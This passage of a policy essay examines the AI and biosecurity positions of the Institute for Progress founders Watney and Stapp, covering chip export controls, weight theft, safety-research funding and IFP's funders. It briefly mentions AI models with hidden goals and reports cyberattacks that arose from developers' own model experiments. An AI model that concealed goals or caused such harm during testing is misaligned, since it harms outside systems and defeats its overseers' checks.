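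The lost revenue matters less while chips are scarce. Nvidia can sell nearly everything it makes, so an H200 built for China may use factory capacity that could have supplied an American customer. CSIS's *Export Controls* attributes this concern to some analysts. If supply catches up with demand, staying out of China will cost more.

The more serious objection is that the controls push China toward self-sufficiency. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* found that the October 2022 controls had "turbocharged" China's drive to make its own technology. But Rhodium also doubted that selling chips again would keep China dependent, because Beijing was committed to self-reliance. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) similarly thought that H200 sales would ease China's shortage in the short term without changing its plans. So even if the 2022 controls did speed up China's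 drive, reversing them would give China computing power without restoring its dependence.

Huawei is also less self-sufficient than it can appear. It obtained more than two million dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, through shell companies that evaded the controls. In Semafor's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global*, the analyst Gregory Allen said Huawei's chips are "lousy" because export controls cut the company off from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in December 2025 that China didn't plan to make a chip better than the H200 until the end of 2027 at the earliest.

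Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* based its case for chip sales on evidence that AI progress had levelled off. Models have improved a great deal since, so the argument no longer has that support. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues, more plausibly, that chip controls alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI. Stapp's post is about keeping a lead, which doesn't require the controls to stop China.

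His post leaves out what the United States might get in return. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that resuming Nvidia's H20 sales had been necessary to restart Chinese shipments of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. But McGuire thought the United States had received nothing for the H200 beyond its share of the revenue.

Congress has tried to take some control of these decisions. The GAIN AI Act would have given American customers first refusal on advanced chips. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the act covered even older chips designed to comply with the rules. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* reports that Nvidia told National Review the act addressed "a problem that does not exist". The Senate passed the act as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators dropped it after the White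 House and Nvidia lobbied against it, according to Lawfare.

Representative Brian Mast then introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would treat chip exports somewhat like arms sales. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the bill would require the government to notify Congress before adversaries could buy any chip at least as capable as the H20. Lawmakers would have 30 days to block a sale.

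A rule in January 2026 let the Commerce Department approve H200 exports case by case. In July the department was still issuing licences as the bill advanced in the Senate, according to Nair's *US Approves H200 Chip Sales to Chinese Firms as Senate Advances Bill*. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told Congress that the shipments were "trivial". If so, the sales have so far done little of either the harm Stapp feared or the good their supporters promised. Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate in China, where some commentators doubt that Chinese companies should buy the chips at all.

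### Talent, stolen models and privacy

Stapp also wants the United States to compete for skilled immigrants. He published *The Case for High-Skilled Immigration Reform* in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared. The path-dependence argument in the founders' joint essay and Watney's 2018 figures on foreign computer science students connect immigration to AI. More visas would strengthen American laboratories directly, whereas chip controls hold back their rivals.

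Watney (2023), in *Written Testimony of Caleb Watney*, told a House committee that theft could undermine the export controls on China. A model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, are stored in a file that a thief can copy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said that summer that his company could not stop a government determined to steal them. Watney wanted federal research on "confidential computing", which would keep weights encrypted while a company trained and ran a model. An attacker would then have to break into the hardware. The methods were still immature, however, and slowed models considerably.

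Stealing a model's weights would undo only part of what the controls achieve. A country that stole them would save the cost of training that model, but it would still need chips to run it for millions of users and to train the next one. Watney's worry and Stapp's therefore call for different defences, and success with one doesn't remove the need for the other.

In a footnote, Watney also suggested that better privacy technology might let democracies compete in AI without feeling they had to compromise their citizens' privacy. He credited the idea to a 2020 paper by Tim Hwang. Federated learning, for example, trains a model on data that stays on many separate devices, and homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it. Such methods would help most in fields like medicine, where hospitals have useful records but can't freely share them.

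## How they treat AI risk

Watney testified to two House science subcommittees on 18 October 2023, asking for public money for AI safety research, including work on encrypting model weights. His testimony is the fullest account either founder has given of what government should do about AI risk. He neither proposed new rules for AI developers nor argued against them. None of Stapp's signed work at IFP is about AI regulation as such, but he has backed stricter oversight of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and one of his papers on the subject also covers AI tools for biology.

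### What Watney asked Congress to fund

Watney argued that the government should fund AI research even though companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, because the direction of research matters as well as the amount. Companies make money by finding commercial uses for a model, and much less by working out in general how models reach their decisions. Capabilities had therefore grown quickly, while reliability, fairness and security had not kept up. He thought public money could correct this, as it had for solar and wind power and the early internet.

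His first priority was interpretability, research into how an AI model produces its outputs. He argued that it would help regardless of which AI risks people feared, since hospitals, courts and banks would need to know why a system had reached a decision. As an early sign of progress, he cited a paper from that month in which Anthropic researchers broke down the activity of a very small language model into thousands of features, many of which a person could recognise. He wanted a much larger effort, on the scale of the Human Genome Project.

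The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and cost about $3 billion. Watney conceded that the analogy was imperfect, and it has at least two problems. Companies replace their leading AI models every few months, while the human genome barely changed as biologists mapped it. A thirteen-year programme that began in 2023 would finish in 2036, when nobody would still be using the models it started with. Access is also harder, because the most capable models belong to companies that can refuse it, whereas biologists could get DNA from any volunteer. The comparison works better as a claim about the size of the effort and about building shared methods that carry over from one model to the next.

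The second priority was defensive cybersecurity. Watney thought AI might let a small group paralyse hospital systems or a regional electricity grid. He wanted research that would give defenders the advantage, including work on AI that finds and repairs weaknesses.

He also wanted better evaluations. Many tests were multiple-choice exams that models soon aced, and companies could pick whichever test made their model look best. Few measured what a model could do in an open-ended, realistic setting. For bias and inaccuracy, he suggested copying the Face Recognition Vendor Test, in which a federal standards agency ranks facial recognition systems on a public leaderboard.

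The last priority was privacy. Besides the methods for training on scattered or encrypted data, he recommended differential privacy, which gives a mathematical guarantee that nobody can work out an individual's record from a model's output. He also wanted tools that would let an auditor prove facts about a model, for example that its developer had followed certain safeguards. These tools could be useful beyond privacy, because a regulator could use them to check compliance.

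Watney suggested ways to spend the money. Academics would get computing power through a National AI Research Resource. Agencies would work out how companies could share models with outside testers, and whether the testers needed the original model or the version that customers use. Government could also add to private grants. OpenAI had started a $1 million fund for defensive cybersecurity that year, but Watney called it "orders of magnitude too small to effectively shape research".

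The argument from market failure is sound but incomplete. Watney's best example of interpretability research came from a company, so companies do some of this work. He must therefore mean that they do too little, but he doesn't estimate how much would be enough or propose a budget for any of the four areas.

### Whether rules have to wait for research

Watney summed up his reasoning as "governance is downstream of technological feasibility", meaning that the standards a government can set depend on what engineers can achieve. For instance, a law against AI models with hidden goals would do little if nobody could look inside a model and check for them. Better interpretability would let inspectors test for such goals.

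Watney also presented research as a way to make better regulation cheaper to comply with. A requirement to use confidential computing, for instance, would have been very expensive in 2023 because of the loss of speed. If research removed most of that cost, he said, the United States could "enforce higher cybersecurity standards across the board". He said innovation would ease several trade-offs, such as those between privacy and transparency and between security and the cost of compliance, but would not remove them.

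The weakness in the phrase is that regulation can also drive technology. The Clean Air Act of 1970 told American carmakers to cut their main pollutants by about 90% within roughly five years, before they knew how. They got some extra time, but most new cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. Stapp and Potter cite this same law as an example of regulation that works. Even Watney's clean energy example involved more than research money, since many states also required utilities to buy renewable power.

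A government can require companies to report accidents, or to let outside testers in before a release, without new technology. Watney's claim is strongest for standards about what goes on inside a model and weakest for rules about how a company behaves.

### What has happened since 2023

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included part of Watney's agenda. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* reported that it called for investment in "AI interpretability, control, and robustness breakthroughs" and for a better science of evaluation. Watney had co-written IFP's advice on federal AI research the month before, though that doesn't show he influenced the plan. The plan didn't specify how much funding this research would get, and companies still didn't have to evaluate their models. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits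 on advanced AI, called the plan "at best a start" and regretted that it didn't explicitly discuss losing control of AI.

The strongest case against relying on research alone comes from accidents during development. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) write in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that badly designed experiments at AI companies that summer led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models involved were not yet available to the public. Watney had worried about malicious groups using AI to attack hospitals and power grids, but these attacks came from the developers' own tests. MacCarthy and Beier argue that the companies' procedures were inadequate to prevent foreseeable harm, and they want legal measures to make development itself safe.

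If the harm was foreseeable, a lack of scientific knowledge was not the main problem. Engineers have isolated risky software from the internet for decades, and a company that skips such a precaution needs an incentive to take it more than a research grant. But MacCarthy and Beier also describe alignment, the problem of getting AI models to do what people intend, as technically unsolved. Congress can't solve it by ordering companies to comply, so Watney's research is needed too.

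Public funding without binding rules can therefore produce better tests, cheaper safeguards and more people who know how to use them. Companies that want to be careful will probably adopt much of this. But funding can't make a reluctant company admit an auditor, report an accident or delay a training run. Under Watney's proposal for sharing models, agencies could design an excellent system for giving outsiders access, and the company with the most worrying model could still decline.

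### Superintelligence and the safety of science

The testimony doesn't mention superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or the possibility that humans could lose control of it. Watney appealed to listeners "no matter what your concerns" about AI. That was probably good politics in a hearing with members of both parties, but it avoids the question of which dangers would justify more than research.

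Earlier, while working at the R Street Institute, Watney discussed the prospects for superintelligent AI and the assumptions behind it on a Cato Institute podcast. R Street's notice, *Caleb Watney appears in Cato’s ‘Building Tomorrow’*, lists the topics but not his conclusions.

IFP came closer to the general question in a nine-part 2024 podcast, *The "Metascience 101" Podcast Series*, credited to Watney, Esche and Hwang. The sixth episode is about whether faster science conflicts with safety. Institute for Progress' *The “Metascience 101” Podcast Series* lists its speakers as the journalist Dylan Matthews, the economist Tyler Cowen, Matt Clancy and Jacob Trefethen. In *Metascience podcast on science and safety*, Cowen (2024) quotes himself as saying that the long-run danger of growth is mainly war, because a society with more productive power almost always has more destructive power too.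 This worry about progress is Cowen's, and it is more serious than any in the founders' 2022 essay. Watney speaks in the next episode, which The Macroscience Podcast's *Metascience 101* describes as a discussion of scientific institutions and political legitimacy.

### Stapp on dangerous biology

Stapp is willing to regulate research that could start a pandemic. In October 2023, a week before Watney testified, the Institute for Progress (IFP) filed a comment with the White House science office titled *Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research*, which appears among Stapp's publications. It dealt with experiments that could make a virus or toxin more dangerous. The comment supported a single federal policy for all federally funded research, to replace a patchwork that left a lot to universities. It recommended spot audits and suggested that a university's safety record could count when it applied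 for grants. It would also have ended blanket exemptions, except for work on treatments and vaccines for a virus already spreading in a declared emergency.

Deciding which experiments to cover was the hard part. The proposed policy applied where researchers could "reasonably anticipate" a more dangerous pathogen, and IFP wanted to define that phrase with numbers where possible. Its example was Newcastle disease, which infects birds. Under federal rules, a strain is virulent if it scores 0.7 or more on an index of how sick it makes day-old chicks, or if one of its proteins has a sequence linked to virulence. Where no such measure existed, a team of forecasters at the National Institutes of Health would estimate the probability that an experiment would cross a threshold, relying partly on their own judgement.

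This is a good answer to Watney's claim about feasibility, and it comes from his own think tank. A regulator can set a threshold before the science is settled if it is willing to act on expert estimates that will sometimes be wrong.

In the comment, the Institute for Progress (IFP) also wanted the policy to specify which computational tools should face limits on public access, such as algorithms that can predict a pathogen's virulence. It thought the government should reconsider whether developers ought to open-source the most advanced AI tools for biological design. This is the closest either founder comes, in their signed IFP work, to supporting a restriction on AI models themselves. These proposals concern only biological risks, and alongside them IFP called for regular expert workshops to weigh security against innovation.

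Stapp and ten others, most of them biosecurity specialists, then signed a letter to congressional leaders. In *Congress Can Improve our Pandemic Preparedness* (Institute for Progress, 2024), they asked Congress to strengthen the Federal Select Agent Program, which oversees public and private laboratories that work with listed pathogens and toxins. They wanted it to cover synthetic and modified versions of those agents, and they supported an anonymous system for reporting accidents without blame.

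A third paper, the Institute for Progress' *Biosecurity in the Trump Era* (2024), published after that year's election, proposed tightening some rules and loosening others. It called for a central federal register of biological laboratories. At the time, only laboratories with the highest level of containment or with listed agents had to register, while Canada and Britain kept comprehensive registers. The paper also criticised the Food and Drug Administration for holding up COVID-19 tests until 29 February 2020, and recommended that regulators judge home tests partly on how quickly and widely people could get them.

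In biology, Stapp favours rules where an accident could kill large numbers of outsiders, and fewer rules where delay would lead to deaths. Registration and blame-free reporting would seem to suit AI companies after the accidents of 2026. But biologists have a list of known pathogens and some idea of what each one does, while a general AI model has countless uses. Much of the 2023 comment also relies on conditions attached to federal grants, which would have little effect on companies that pay for their own research. Stapp doesn't compare the two fields in his signed work, so his positions on biology can't establish how he would regulate AI.

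### State laws and calls to slow down

Two of the main disputes in American AI policy since 2025 have been over whether Congress should preempt, or override, state AI laws and whether the leading companies should slow down. Neither man's signed work at IFP deals with these questions, and neither is known to have taken a public position on them, though Stapp may have done so on social media.

In mid-2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a proposed pause on state AI laws from a budget bill. LawAI judged that the pause would have virtually eliminated AI-specific state regulation and "replaced it with nothing". The White House tried again in March 2026, asking Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which WLF (2026)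 describes as a nationwide regulatory framework. Obernolte, a Republican, had co-chaired the hearing where Watney testified.

Stapp's biosafety comment doesn't establish his position on preemption, even though it objects to a "patchwork" in much the same words that opponents of state AI laws use. In it, Stapp supported a single federal policy because the existing rules left gaps. A preemption law might set a strong national standard or merely cancel state standards, and someone could support the first and oppose the second.

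Calls to slow down also vary a good deal. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Later in July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The blogger thezvi wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most signers want AI to improve at least as fast as their opponents want it to, and mainly want to avoid a sudden, extreme acceleration.

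The letter's request for tools fits Watney's reasoning well, since governments can't enforce a limit on automated research until they can detect it. But the signers want the tools so that somebody can hold development back, and Watney doesn't say in his testimony when, if ever, he would support that.

### Who pays for IFP, and who objects

The Institute for Progress's (IFP's) funding has become more sensitive as the AI debate has grown more partisan. Its team page lists the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the Smith Richardson Foundation among its supporters. IFP accepts no donations from corporations or foreign governments. The vast majority of its support is unrestricted, so staff can choose their own projects, although a foundation that dislikes the results can decline to renew its funding. The page doesn't list amounts, so it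 is hard to judge how much IFP depends on any one funder.

Opponents of AI regulation have focused their attacks on effective altruism, the movement whose test for choosing causes Watney and Stapp borrowed. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that Pentagon officials were attacking the movement by name, and that one of them, Emil Michael, called its ideology "dangerous". These officials suspect that its followers exaggerate the danger of AI to slow American companies down. IFP is vulnerable to guilt by association because Open Philanthropy has long funded work on AI safety and Watney now runs its successor's American AI policy programme.

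The suspicion fits IFP's record poorly. Much of Stapp's writing is about removing regulation so that companies can build faster. The suspicion doesn't fit IFP's funder, Open Philanthropy, either. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier quotes Open Philanthropy's view that growing regulation is "artificially creating scarcity, raising costs and slowing progress". It said this when committing more than $100 million over three years to economic growth and scientific progress, through the fund that Watney now oversees.

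Critics on the left have roughly the opposite worry. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that the industry and its allies have treated innovation and regulation as opposed, and that government support for AI is replacing accountability. It also objects that most AI safety work has been voluntary and led by industry, with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI helping to develop the standards.

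Several of Watney's proposals are open to that objection. He wanted industry experts on the panels that review research grants, and he suggested that the National Science Foundation pool money with companies such as OpenAI. He also backed the National AI Research Resource, which the AI Now Institute says began as a counterweight to concentrated corporate power before the Biden administration recast it as a project for national competitiveness. His public leaderboard, however, would reduce companies' influence, because they would no longer choose their own tests. A legislator who would rather not regulate can also vote for interpretability research and treat the problem as dealt with, though Watney never offered research as a substitute for rules.

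IFP's ban on corporate donations answers only part of this criticism. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving's next wave of money, estimated at $40 billion a year, depended on two AI companies' stock market listings. The funder also supports Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, so its money does pay for scrutiny of the industry. But a strict law that lowered the companies' share prices could also shrink the budget for AI safety. This gives the funder a conflict of interest that a think tank's ban on corporate donations doesn't remove.

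Neither man appears to have answered these accusations directly. The closest thing to a reply is Watney's statement on joining Coefficient Giving, where he said the job takes "a rare balance of ambition and pluralism".
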